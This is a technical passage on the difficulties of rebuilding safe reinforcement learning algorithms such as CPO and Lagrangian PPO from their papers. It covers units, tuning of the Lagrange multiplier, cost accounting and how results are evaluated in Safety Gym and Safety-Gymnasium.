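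The line search's acceptance test is unclear when the policy is over the cost limit. In the pseudocode, the line search enforces the sample estimates of the cost and trust-region constraints. This works for a policy under the limit but, taken literally, can block progress for one over it. The proposed step is typically chosen so that the predicted cost equals the limit. If that step fails the KL test, shortening it leaves the predicted cost above the limit, so it fails the cost test instead. A recovery step normally cannot pass the cost test at any length, because CPO uses recovery only when no update within the trust region is predicted to reach the limit.

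The 2017 program must have used a looser rule in these cases, but the paper does not include it. OmniSafe's rule forbids any rise in predicted cost if the policy is over the limit, and allows a rise of at most the remaining margin if it is under. The mismatched units undermine this rule too. At an episode cost of 20, the code allows the predicted cost to rise by 5 per step, but a step in Safety Gym can cost at most 1, so the test never rejects anything.

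The paper is also unclear about whether the line search must improve the predicted reward. The pseudocode does not require this, but the appendix describes the line search as the one TRPO uses, and TRPO implementations usually do require it. OmniSafe rejects a step that lowers the predicted reward only if the policy started under the limit. For the trust-region test, OmniSafe's source code rejects any step whose KL divergence exceeds δ, but the code in its guide allows up to 1.5δ.

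### The theorem and the program

A rebuilt version of CPO can go far over its constraint limit without containing a bug. CPO's reputation owes a lot to its guarantee, but the guarantee is too weak to rule out such violations, and it applies to a different procedure from the one being rebuilt.

Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that keeps every policy within the limit, provided that the initial policy is. It adds a safety margin to the predicted cost that grows with the distance between the old and new policies. They don't use it, because the margin is so large when γ is close to 1 that the steps might be tiny. CPO replaces the margin with the trust region and gets a weaker result. If an update solves the trust-region problem exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

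d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old. With the paper's settings, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the second term is about 5,600 times ε. If each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 200, so the bound is higher than the worst possible cost whenever ε is above 0.036. This happens if the new policy's choice in even one state adds one unsafe step in every 28 attempts. The theorem shows that the possible violation shrinks as δ does, but it rules out very little at these settings.

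Even this bound assumes exact advantages, exact averages over states, and an exact solution to the original problem rather than to its approximation. The program has none of these. Its estimate of c alone can be far off. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, for their wheeled robots. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, a policy with a true cost of 30 will quite often appear to be under a limit of 25. The theorem doesn't cover recovery steps, because it applies only to updates that satisfy the predicted cost constraint.

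Descriptions of CPO often blur this distinction. The abstract of the 2017 paper and Achiam (2021), *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, both state a guarantee of "near-constraint satisfaction" at each iteration, but the 2017 paper's related work section omits the "near". OmniSafe's guide reverses the inequality in one of the underlying results, which turns an upper bound on the new policy's cost into a lower bound that cannot show the policy is safe.

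Whether a rebuilt CPO keeps to the limit therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the theorem. How well the program controls cost has to be tested by experiment, as Achiam and colleagues did. They introduced cost shaping specifically to offset approximation errors, and in their tests it did so almost completely, though CPO came close to satisfying the limit without it. Ray and colleagues left cost shaping out of their version and blamed approximation errors for its violations in Safety Gym.

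## Rebuilding Lagrangian and penalty methods

Lagrangian methods are much easier to program than CPO because they adjust λ, the weight on the cost, gradually instead of solving for it at every update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that adding a multiplier turns PPO into a constrained algorithm with "relatively small code changes". But a paper that prints only the formula leaves many choices to the programmer, some of which can change the weight on the cost a thousandfold.

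### The PPO-Lagrangian update

The method starts from the Lagrangian, J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), which puts reward and excess cost into one number. The policy changes so as to increase this number, and λ changes so as to decrease it. One update goes as follows:

1. The program runs the current policy for a batch of steps and averages the cost of the episodes that finished, which gives an estimate of J_C.
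2. It sets λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is the multiplier's learning rate.
3. It estimates the reward advantage A_R and the cost advantage A_C of every action in the batch, usually with a critic for each, as CPO does.
4. It combines them into A = A_R − λA_C.
5. It passes A to PPO, which updates the policy as if A were an ordinary advantage.

The multiplier λ is the amount of reward needed to offset one unit of cost. Suppose an action adds 0.5 to the expected reward and 0.1 to the expected cost. With λ = 2, its combined advantage is 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3, so PPO makes the action more likely. Raising λ to 6 lowers the combined advantage to −0.1, and PPO makes the action less likely.

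PPO replaces CPO's trust region with clipping, which is simpler. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the action's estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where "clip" limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. Once ρ has left that range in the direction that increases ρA, moving it further does not increase the minimum.

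### The units of the excess cost

The learning rate η means little unless the reader knows how the program measures J_C − d. Suppose a policy's cost stays at 60 per 1,000-step episode, the limit is 25, η = 0.01, and λ starts at 0.

| Measure of the excess | Excess | Rise in λ per update | Updates until λ passes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total per episode | 35 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Discounted total (γ = 0.99) | 3.5 | 0.035 | 29 |
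| Fraction of the limit | 1.4 | 0.014 | 72 |
| Average per step | 0.035 | 0.00035 | 2,858 |

A run of 10 million steps with batches of 30,000 has only 333 updates, so λ would end at about 0.12 in per-step units. The agent would train almost as if it were using plain PPO, and the programmer might conclude that PPO-Lagrangian cannot control cost.

Mixing units makes the formulas wrong in CPO, but here it only rescales η, so a program with per-step costs and η = 10 behaves exactly like one with episode totals and η = 0.01. Copying η from a paper without its units is risky because papers use different units. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses undiscounted episode totals, while *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) divides the excess by the limit in its own algorithm, RADPO.

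The choice of optimiser can make the units irrelevant. Many programs update λ with Adam, which divides each step by a running average of the gradient's size. If the excess stays constant, Adam raises λ by about η per update, whether the excess is 35 or 0.035. In the example, λ would reach 1 after about 100 updates in any units. Simsir and colleagues list a multiplier learning rate of 0.035 for their PPO-Lagrangian baseline but do not name the optimiser. With an excess of 35, that learning rate raises λ by about 1.2 per update under the plain rule and by 0.035 under Adam.

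Adam also behaves differently once the policy is safe. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) compared optimisers outside reinforcement learning, training neural networks under a limit on how many connections they may use. The multiplier updated by Adam dropped quickly as soon as the network met the limit.

### Starting value, upper bound and timing

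OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a high starting value or learning rate for the Lagrange multiplier can lead to low reward, and that low ones can lead to constraint violations. A paper may give both numbers without making clear what they refer to.

The appendix by Simsir and colleagues is unusually thorough, but it leaves the starting value of the multiplier λ unclear for one baseline, SAC-Lagrangian. This method adds λ to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored past experience as well as new data. According to the text, Adam updates log λ. The settings table gives a starting value of 0.001 on some tasks and 0 on others, but 0 has no logarithm. Perhaps the table gives log λ, in which case λ starts at or just above 1.

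The difference persists throughout training. A run on the swimming task has 1 million steps in 1,000-step episodes, and λ changes once per episode with a learning rate of 0.0001. These roughly 1,000 updates can change log λ by only about 0.1, or λ by about 10%, so λ stays near 0.001 on one reading and near 1 on the other. If the program updates λ directly instead of its logarithm, λ could climb from 0.001 to about 0.1. The researchers released their code with the paper, which should settle the question, but a reader with only the text would have to guess.

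An upper bound on λ matters most when an agent spends a long time over the limit. In the example with episode totals, 100 updates at a cost of 60 bring λ to 35. If the cost then drops to 20, λ falls by only 0.05 per update and needs 700 updates to return to zero, more than twice the length of the run. With a bound of 10, it needs 200. Simsir and colleagues use a bound of 10 for RADPO and 100 for SAC-Lagrangian. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a repeatable way to set the bound for a multiplier that changes during deployment. The method runs the trained models on some of the training tasks with λ fixed at values from 0.3 to 1,000, then sets the bound at the largest value up to which the average reward stays above 75% of its level without a penalty.

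Programs also differ in how often they update λ. The SAC-Lagrangian baseline updates it once per finished episode on the Circle tasks, where the robot earns reward for driving around a circle, but at every learning step on the goal-reaching tasks, after an initial delay. Training lasts 3 million steps on both, which gives about 3,000 updates on the Circle tasks and roughly 700,000 on the goal-reaching tasks. RADPO updates λ only when episodes finish, and the learning rate for λ ranges from 0.002 to 0.12 across ten tasks. The swimming task needed a high rate because its episodes never end early, so λ is updated less often.

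Averaging the cost over time adds a further delay. For PPO-Lagrangian, the same appendix gives an averaging window of 100 epochs, in navigation runs that last only 150 epochs. If that is correct, λ responds to the average cost over most of the run so far. If "epochs" is a mistake for "episodes", the window covers only five epochs.

### Combining the two advantages

As λ grows, so does the combined advantage, and a large λ can make the policy change too much at once. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide by 1 + λ, which gives

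A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).

When λ = 9, dividing the objective by 1 + λ gives the reward a weight of 0.1 and the cost a weight of 0.9. Without the division, the weights are 1 and 9. The balance between reward and cost is the same, but the gradient is ten times larger.

Dividing by 1 + λ has no effect if the program normalises the advantages after combining them, rather than before, because normalisation cancels any common factor.

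If the program instead normalises A_R and A_C separately before combining them, the effective multiplier is λσ_R/σ_C, where σ_R and σ_C are the standard deviations of A_R and A_C. With σ_R = 1 and σ_C = 0.1, a λ of 1 has the effect of a λ of 10. As unsafe events become rarer during training, σ_C tends to shrink, so the same λ penalises each event more heavily. In a batch with no unsafe events, σ_C may reflect little more than errors in the cost critic, which normalisation then magnifies.

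Some earlier methods used a single critic and treated reward minus λ times cost as the reward. Stooke and colleagues train separate critics because λ may change quickly, and a combined critic would still reflect the old λ. They also apply PPO's clipping to reward and cost separately. If A_R = A_C = 1 and λ = 1, the combined advantage is 0, so the action contributes no gradient when the combined objective is clipped once. With separate clipping, the two terms cancel only while the probability ratio ρ stays within the clipping range. If ρ rises above 1 + ε, the reward term becomes constant and the cost term pushes the probability back down.

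### PID control of the multiplier

With the plain update, λ lags behind the cost. It keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. The high λ then pushes the cost well below the limit, λ slowly declines, and the cost climbs again. Engineers call this integral control because λ depends on the sum of past errors.

Stooke and colleagues add the other two terms of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard tool for regulating machinery. Let Δ = J_C − d. At every update, the program computes

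- I ← max(0, I + Δ), the accumulated excess;
- D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C), the latest rise in cost;
- λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

The proportional term K_P Δ responds immediately to the current excess and falls to zero when the cost returns to the limit. The derivative term K_D D raises λ when the cost is rising, even while the cost is still under the limit. If K_P and K_D are both 0, the rule reduces to the plain update with η = K_I.

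In tests on four Safety Gym environments, with four runs per setting, adding the proportional term reduced the total violation during training for all values of K_I below 0.1. The plain update could also suppress the oscillations if K_I was high enough, but then λ swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward.

Copying the pseudocode will not reproduce the controller used for these results. The researchers mention in the text that they smoothed the proportional and derivative terms, but they give the amount of smoothing only in a supplementary table. In that table, the derivative is calculated from costs 15 updates apart, whereas the pseudocode uses consecutive ones. The table also lists "cost scaling 1/10" without explaining where it applies.

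That last entry can matter a lot. If the cost has been 60 for three updates, with K_P = 0.25, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0, then ignoring smoothing, λ = 0.25 × 35 + 0.01 × 105 = 9.8. Dividing by 1 + λ gives the cost 91% of the weight. If the scaling applies to the controller's input, λ is 0.98 and the cost gets 49%. The original code is public, so in this case a reader can check where the scaling applies.

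Later papers can introduce errors when they restate the rule. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) prints a version that adds the three terms to the previous λ instead of computing λ afresh. The proportional term then accumulates too, so with K_P = 0.25 a constant excess of 35 would raise λ by at least 8.75 at every update. The paper's experiments used an existing implementation, so the error probably affects only readers who program the printed equation.

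The benefit of PID control has also been hard to confirm. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and an ordinary Lagrangian version of TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a car drives to a goal, the two earned the same average reward. PID-Lagrangian had a slightly lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with at least 64 for the ordinary version.

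Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID control still lags and is sensitive to its settings. They replace it with active disturbance rejection control, another technique from control engineering, and report up to 74% fewer safety violations.

### IPO and P3O

Two other methods modify PPO without learning a multiplier. Gu's list has the label "Not Find Code" for both.

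Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), which Liu, Ding and Liu proposed in 2019, adds a barrier to PPO's objective:

(1/t) log(d − J_C),

where t is a positive constant. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so an agent that starts on the safe side has a strong incentive to stay there. Differentiating the barrier shows that it puts a weight of 1/(t(d − J_C)) on the cost. With t = 20 and d = 25, this weight is 0.01 at a cost of 20, 0.05 at a cost of 24 and 0.5 at a cost of 24.9. A larger t lets the agent get closer to the limit before the weight becomes substantial.

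IPO's logarithm is undefined at a cost of 60, which is over the limit. A program that computes the weight directly would still run, but it would get −0.0014 and slightly reward the agent for incurring cost. Stooke and colleagues point out that methods of this kind usually assume the policy is already under the limit, which is a problem when agents are randomly initialised or cost estimates are noisy. Anyone rebuilding IPO therefore needs a rule for policies over the limit, such as a large fixed weight, and that rule may apply during much of early training.

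Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), which Linrui Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, can start from an unsafe policy. It maximises

L_R − κ max(0, L_C),

where L_R is PPO's usual objective, L_C is the predicted excess cost after the update, and κ is a penalty weight. The penalty is zero while the predicted cost is under the limit and grows in proportion to the excess above it.

This penalty applies only to cost above the limit, unlike a fixed penalty for every unsafe event. Let λ* be the multiplier at the best permitted policy, which is the extra reward the agent could gain per unit of extra cost there. If the penalty weight κ is larger than λ*, exceeding the limit loses more than it gains, and under the theory's assumptions the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one. The designer therefore only needs a number above λ*, but a very large κ makes the policy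 react strongly whenever a noisy cost estimate crosses the limit.

P3O also has CPO's problem with units. Its L_C adds the average cost advantage, which is per step, to (1 − γ)(J_C − d). For undiscounted totals over 1,000 steps, the factor should be 1/1,000 instead of 1 − γ. At a cost of 60, the second term is then 0.035. It is 0.35 if the programmer keeps 1 − γ with γ = 0.99, and 35 if the programmer omits the factor. Without the factor, the penalty would stay on throughout almost any update that starts over the limit and stay off in almost any that starts under it. The same mistake has a similar effect in CPO.

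### How much tuning matters

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how reward and cost depend on the Lagrange multiplier λ. They trained PPO agents with fixed multipliers on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Point robot, trying 25 values on tasks such as Circle and Goal. They trained each agent for 10 million steps and averaged the results over ten seeds. The best multiplier, at which the cost met the limit of 25, differed from task to task, and larger values reduced the reward.

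The plain update then set λ, starting from 0.001 with η = 0.035. It matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and earned more reward on the other two, Button and Push, although training on Push had not fully converged. The learning curves suggest that this was because the agent with an adjustable λ first learned to earn reward and then corrected its cost, whereas a fixed λ made it cautious from the start. Fixing λ throughout training, even at the best final value, could therefore give a different result.

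A second experiment used six seeds to compare the plain update with a controller that had only proportional and integral terms. The table gives the best reward within the limit, and the percentage of time steps over the limit after the agent first reached it.

| Task | Reward, plain | Reward, PI | Over limit, plain | Over limit, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
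| Goal | 18.76 | Never reached limit | 47.3% | Never reached limit |
| Button | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control needs careful tuning, and they acknowledge that they tried only one configuration. It used very low gains of 0.0001 for both K_P and K_I, so an excess of 35 added only 0.0035 to λ through the proportional term. Stooke and colleagues used a K_P of 0.25 or 1 in their main tests. The integral gain was also 350 times smaller than the plain update's learning rate. The failure on Goal may therefore show only that λ rose too slowly. Even so, a team that has to choose its own settings could realistically get the same result.

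Lim and Yoo tested many more settings: every combination of two values of K_P, five of K_I and three of K_D, with five seeds each, for 150 runs. In their task, a ball rolls around a circle under three constraints: a boundary, a maximum speed and a minimum speed. K_I ranged from 0.0001 to 1, and only 0.001 kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. Each curve averages over the other two parameters, so a good combination elsewhere in the grid could have gone unnoticed. In their main comparison, PPO-Lagrangian ran with K_I = 0.005 and failed to follow the circle reliably, perhaps partly because of that choice.

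The policy's learning rate can matter just as much. For SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, the easier of the Point robot's two constrained goal-reaching tasks, Simsir and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000005. When they raised it to 0.0003, a common default for SAC, the reward fell to about zero. However, they used 0.0003 for SAC-Lagrangian on their velocity and Circle tasks. Someone rebuilding the method from a description that omitted the learning rate would probably try the default first and might blame the algorithm for the failure.

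The same baseline needed a floor on its cost critic's estimates. Costs are never negative, and with γ = 0.99 the true discounted total lies between 0 and 100, but without the floor the estimates fell to about −800. The policy is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost, so it favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and nothing in the training objective stops the estimates from falling further. A programmer could not tell from the method's formulas that the floor is needed.

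Other evidence supports the same conclusion but comes from papers promoting an alternative. *CSPO* (2026) found PPO-Lagrangian much more sensitive than its own method to the starting value and learning rate of λ. High starting values often made the agent too cautious, and low ones could lead to long periods of constraint violation.

Tuning a baseline can change the problem it solves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tuned its Lagrangian baseline by searching over the cost limit as well as the multiplier's step size, then chose the combination with the fewest violations among those that solved the task. This is a reasonable way to get a strong baseline, but nobody can reproduce it without knowing the selected cost limit.

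### The unstated details of PPO

A rebuilt PPO-Lagrangian also inherits every uncertainty about PPO. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined nine details of PPO's code that the algorithm's description treated as minor or left out, including scaling the rewards, normalising the observations and lowering the learning rate over time. These details accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. Removing them left PPO performing roughly like plain TRPO, and adding them to TRPO brought it roughly to PPO's level.

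Two years later, Huang, Dossa and colleagues (2022) published *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a guide to reproducing the results of OpenAI's PPO program. Thirteen of the details apply to PPO in general, and nine more apply to tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot. The team could compile the list because OpenAI's code was public. In 2025, Hundal and colleagues still found large differences between public PPO implementations.

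In a Lagrangian method, some of these details also affect safety, most clearly reward scaling. Dividing the rewards by 10 without changing the costs makes each unit of cost weigh ten times as much against the reward at the same λ. Stooke and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying the rewards in Safety Gym by 0.1 and by 10. Training with K_I = 0.01 on the original rewards went the same way as training with K_I = 0.1 on the enlarged rewards or K_I = 0.001 on the reduced ones. PPO programs often scale rewards by a running estimate of their spread, so the relative weight of reward and cost can change as the agent improves.

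As a remedy, Stooke and colleagues proposed rescaling the cost gradient at every update to the same length as the reward gradient. With this change, the learning curves were nearly identical across the hundredfold range of reward scales. This step is optional in their method, so a reimplementer needs to know whether a given result used it.

ALGD, published in 2026, uses a Lagrangian to guide a diffusion policy, which produces each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Simsir and colleagues found that its released code includes a loss term that the paper does not describe. When they removed the term, the agent failed to learn anything useful. A program written from the paper alone would probably have failed in the same way.

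## Cost accounting, environments and evaluation

A correct implementation of a paper's algorithm can still produce a different cost from the published one, because the cost also depends on how the experimenters add up unsafe events, which version of the robots they simulate, and which episodes they average.

### Discounted and undiscounted cost

Many papers define the constraint with a discounted cost but report the undiscounted sum over an episode. *CSPO*, for instance, defines cost as a discounted total, sets γ to 0.99, and uses a cost limit of 25 on all nine tasks.

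If an agent does something unsafe on 2.5% of its steps, spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, the plain sum of its costs is 25. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum is 0.025 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …), or about 2.5, because the series adds up to almost exactly 100. A reimplementer who took the definition literally and applied the limit of 25 to the discounted sum would allow ten times as many violations, or about 250 unsafe steps per episode.

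On an easy task, this mistake removes the constraint. In the benchmark tables of OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, plain PPO averages a cost of about 56 on PointGoal1. The discounted equivalent is about 5.6, far below the limit of 25, so the multiplier λ would fall to zero and PPO-Lagrangian would behave like plain PPO. The reimplementer would see a cost more than twice the limit and might look for a bug in the multiplier update, even though it would be working correctly.

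Discounting also makes the timing of violations matter. An agent that is unsafe from the first step uses up a discounted limit of 25 within 29 steps, but one that is safe for the first 138 steps can be unsafe on all of the remaining 862 and still meet the limit.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) uses yet another definition, multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ to get an average cost per step. If each step costs at most 1, that average cannot exceed 1, so the paper's limit of 25, taken literally, could never have an effect. The table compares the definitions for violations spread evenly over 1,000 steps.

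| Quantity under the limit | Value at 25 unsafe steps | Unsafe steps allowed by a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Episode sum | 25 | 25 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.995 | 5.0 | 126 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Discounted sum × (1 − γ) | 0.025 | All 1,000 |

The published results usually show whether the program applied the limit to the discounted or the undiscounted sum of costs. Most of the costs in *CSPO* are close to 25, which would be a strange coincidence if the limit had applied to the discounted sum. Implementations usually seem to compare the undiscounted sum with the limit but estimate the cost advantages with γ = 0.99. A violation 300 steps after an action then counts fully towards the limit but has only about 5% of its weight in that action's advantage. This mismatch is separate from the problem of the units of c in CPO, so converting the units does not remove it.

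### Episode endings and the cost of a step

A limit on the episode sum corresponds to a fixed rate of violations only if all episodes have the same length, as they do in Safety Gym. If a robot's episodes end after 200 steps instead of 1,000, perhaps because it falls over, the robot can be unsafe for 12.5% of its steps and still meet a limit of 25.

Some algorithms deliberately end episodes early. OmniSafe includes two such "early terminated" methods, one based on PPO and one on TRPO. Each has a cost of 25.00 ± 0.00 on five of the eight navigation tasks, which suggests that every test episode stopped as soon as its cost reached 25. On CarButton1, where a car has to press the correct buttons, the PPO version earned a reward of 4.47, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.33 with a cost of 55.5. The early terminated method's lower cost doesn't show that it is safer, because it covers only the part of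 the episode before the stop. Plain PPO has a cost of 374 on this task, and an agent that incurred cost at the same rate would reach 25 after about 67 steps. The early terminated agent probably lasts longer than that, given its reward, but the table does not include episode lengths.

When an episode stops at a fixed time limit, such as step 1,000, the robot may be about to enter a hazard. The programmer can either assume that no further cost follows or add the cost critic's prediction of future cost. The first option matches an undiscounted sum over the episode, and the second matches a discounted total over an endless run, which is how *CSPO* defines cost. At a steady cost of 0.025 per step with γ = 0.99, the expected future cost is always 2.5 under the second option. Under the first, it drops towards zero near the end of the episode, which a critic cannot learn properly unless it can observe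 how much time is left.

The cost of a single step can vary too. Safety Gym's software provides a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object, along with a combined cost that is either the sum of these or capped at 1 if any of them is above zero. Ray and colleagues used the capped version. If a robot spends 20 steps pushing a vase through a hazard, its capped cost is 20 and its summed cost is 40, so it meets a limit of 25 only under the capped version.

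Descriptions of the cost can also be misleading. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the cost in its speed-limit tasks as the Euclidean norm of the robot's velocity, which would make the cost equal to the robot's speed. The results in OmniSafe look more like a count of the steps on which the robot went too fast. Plain PPO has a cost of 958 with the Ant robot and 960 with the Humanoid, and no method exceeds 1,000. Someone who rebuilt these tasks from the description alone could create a very different constraint.

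### Observations, batches and training length

Ray and colleagues tried to keep the robot's observations in Safety Gym small, ideally between −1 and 1, but later found that some still became large and suggested shifting and scaling them. Programs often do this with a running mean and standard deviation, which then become part of the trained agent. If someone saves the policy network without them, the agent's test inputs will differ from those it was trained on, and its cost may change for no apparent reason.

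Larger batches let the algorithm measure episode cost more accurately. OmniSafe has one setting with 500 batches of 20,000 steps (10 million in total) and another with 500 batches of 2,048 (about 1 million). With 1,000-step episodes, the smaller batch contains only two complete episodes. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of the batch average is about 21, compared with 6.7 for the larger batch. Unless the program also averages over earlier batches, changes in λ will mostly reflect noise.

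Training length can greatly change the results. OmniSafe lists two rewards for its own PPO on the Humanoid speed-limit task, 1,106 in one table and 9,116 in another. The second comes from agents trained for 10 million steps. The first table's caption does not give a training length, but 1 million steps would explain the gap. *SB-TRPO* trained its agents for 20 million steps, and its method was still improving in both reward and safety in an even longer run on a button-pressing task. Hardware may also matter slightly, since OmniSafe recommends a CPU rather than a GPU to match its published results as closely as possible.

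### From Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym simulates its robots with the MuJoCo physics simulator, through an interface called mujoco-py. Ji and colleagues report that mujoco-py has not been updated or supported since 2021 and works only with specific versions of a compiler. This made Safety Gym increasingly difficult to install. Their replacement, Safety-Gymnasium, connects to MuJoCo directly and installs with a single command.

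Ji and colleagues also adjusted the parameters of the Point and Car robots, which used to oscillate too much as they moved. A steadier robot can probably pass closer to a hazard without touching it, which would allow the same algorithm to earn more reward at the same cost. Scores from Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium are therefore not directly comparable. Full task names begin with "Safexp" in Safety Gym and "Safety" in Safety-Gymnasium, but papers often shorten both to something like "PointGoal1", which could then refer to either version.

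One way to compare results across versions is to express them relative to plain PPO in the same version, as Ray and colleagues do when they average over tasks. In their experiments with the old Point robot, CPO earned about the same reward as PPO, and its excess over the cost limit was 35% of PPO's. For the four Point tasks in OmniSafe, the same calculation gives 31% of PPO's reward and 13% of its excess cost. CPO thus looks far more cautious in the new version, but this may be due to differences other than the robots. The old average includes two box-pushing tasks that OmniSafe's table lacks, and OmniSafe's CPO code has the errors in units and signs described earlier. Separating these causes would require running the same program in both versions.

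A reimplementer checking a 2019 paper's results in Safety-Gymnasium can run a baseline with public code in the new version and see whether the reimplementation beats or loses to it by about as much as in the paper, instead of trying to match the paper's numbers.

### Which episodes count

Policies for these robots usually output a mean and a spread for each action, and training samples the action from that distribution. In a test, the experimenter can keep sampling or always use the mean. The constraint applies to the sampled policy, because the algorithm measures that policy's cost during training. Using the mean may prevent some accidental collisions, but it can also leave a robot stuck, and if it is stuck inside a hazard, every remaining step adds to the cost. *SB-TRPO* averages its results over the last 50 training episodes, so they include the randomness from sampling.

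Papers also differ on when the agent has to be safe. Milosevic and colleagues distinguish "safe exploration", which requires safety throughout training, from "safe convergence", which requires it only of the final policy. They argue that the second suits training in simulation, where accidents harm nobody. *SB-TRPO* also considers only the final policy. By contrast, Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the cost rate, the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. With a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, it should be no higher than 0.025. They acknowledge that a steady cost of 25 and one that swings between 0 and 50 can give the same cost rate.

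When an algorithm's cost swings like that, even the final result depends on the averaging window. The last policy passes if training stops at a low point, but it may fail if training stops slightly later. *CSPO* largely removes this luck by averaging over the last 100 of 500 rounds of training, or 2 million steps. It also reports the share of rounds after the first 30% of training that exceeded the limit. But a long average can make an unstable algorithm look steady, and it doesn't give the cost of any single policy that could be deployed.

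Three sources give results for PPO-Lagrangian on what appears to be the same task, with a limit of 25 and 10 million training steps:

| Source | Reward | Cost | What the ± means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe | 12.96 ± 6.95 | 25.80 ± 34.99 | Standard deviation |
| *CSPO* | 21.78 ± 2.38 | 22.0 ± 1.6 | 95% confidence interval |
| Milosevic and colleagues | 9.4 ± 1.8 | 22.5 ± 10.1 | Spread over five seeds |

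OmniSafe specifies PointGoal1, while the tables in the two papers list only "PointGoal". The scores in both papers fit level 1. Milosevic and colleagues report a cost of 50.7 for plain PPO, which is close to OmniSafe's 55.7 for level 1 and far from its 159.3 for level 2. No constrained method in OmniSafe gets close to a reward of 20 on level 2.

The three costs are similar, but the highest reward is more than twice the lowest. The settings may explain part of the difference in reward. *CSPO* trained PPO-Lagrangian with minibatches of 512 and 10 update iterations per batch of data. Milosevic and colleagues took their baseline settings from the Safety-Gymnasium paper. According to *SB-TRPO*, that paper's accompanying library defaults to 40 iterations and minibatches of 64. A new method that earned a reward of 15 at a permitted cost would easily beat one of these PPO-Lagrangian results and fall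 far short of another.

### What a mean cost hides

OmniSafe's result for PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, a cost of 25.80 ± 34.99, is just above the limit of 25, but the average is too uncertain to show whether the method exceeds it. The mean costs for the navigation tasks in that column are all multiples of 0.02, as they would be if each were averaged over 50 episodes with whole-number costs. Assuming 50 independent episodes, the standard error is about 4.9, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 16 to 36. Episodes from the same trained agent resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

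The standard deviation is also larger than the mean. Since costs cannot be negative, there must be many episodes with a low cost and some with a very high one. The mean and standard deviation do not determine how the costs are distributed, though. Both of these hypothetical agents would match the published figures:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical episode | Cost 0, in 65% of episodes | Cost 15, in 91% of episodes |
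| Bad episode | Cost 73, in 35% of episodes | Cost 139, in 9% of episodes |
| Episodes with no violation | 65% | None |
| Episodes within the limit | 65% | 91% |

Agent A is better if any violation is unacceptable. Agent B is better if a few violations are harmless and the aim is to keep most episodes below a cost of 25, although its bad episodes have nearly twice the cost. A reimplementation could match the published numbers exactly even if it behaved like A and the original behaved like B.

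On the same task, TRPO-Lagrangian has a cost of 22.98 ± 8.45 and a higher reward of 18.51. Its mean cost is only about 3 lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, but its cost varies much less between episodes.

The spread can also come from differences between training runs. *SB-TRPO* reports the share of episodes with no violation at all. For TRPO-Lagrangian on a task where a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit, this share was 0.6 ± 0.5 over five seeds. Three agents that never broke the speed limit and two that always did would give about the same result, so someone who reran the method with a single seed might find it perfectly safe or never safe. The average cost was only 2.1, so the method would still easily meet a cost limit of 25.

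### Limits of 25 and 0

*CSPO* and Milosevic and colleagues use a cost limit of 25, while *SB-TRPO* sets the limit for every baseline to 0. It argues that no number of violations is acceptable when a violation means a collision with a person, and that a positive limit turns the definition of safety into a setting that researchers can tune. The lowest cost at which agents still learn the task ranges from well below 1 on the speed-limit tasks to about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, so a limit of 25 is very generous on some tasks and demanding on others.

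A limit of 0 also avoids some of the accounting problems. If costs are never negative, a discounted sum is zero exactly when the plain sum is zero, and capping the cost of each step makes no difference either. Two papers that both require zero cost are imposing the same requirement, whatever their formulas. (The choices can still affect how the agent learns.)

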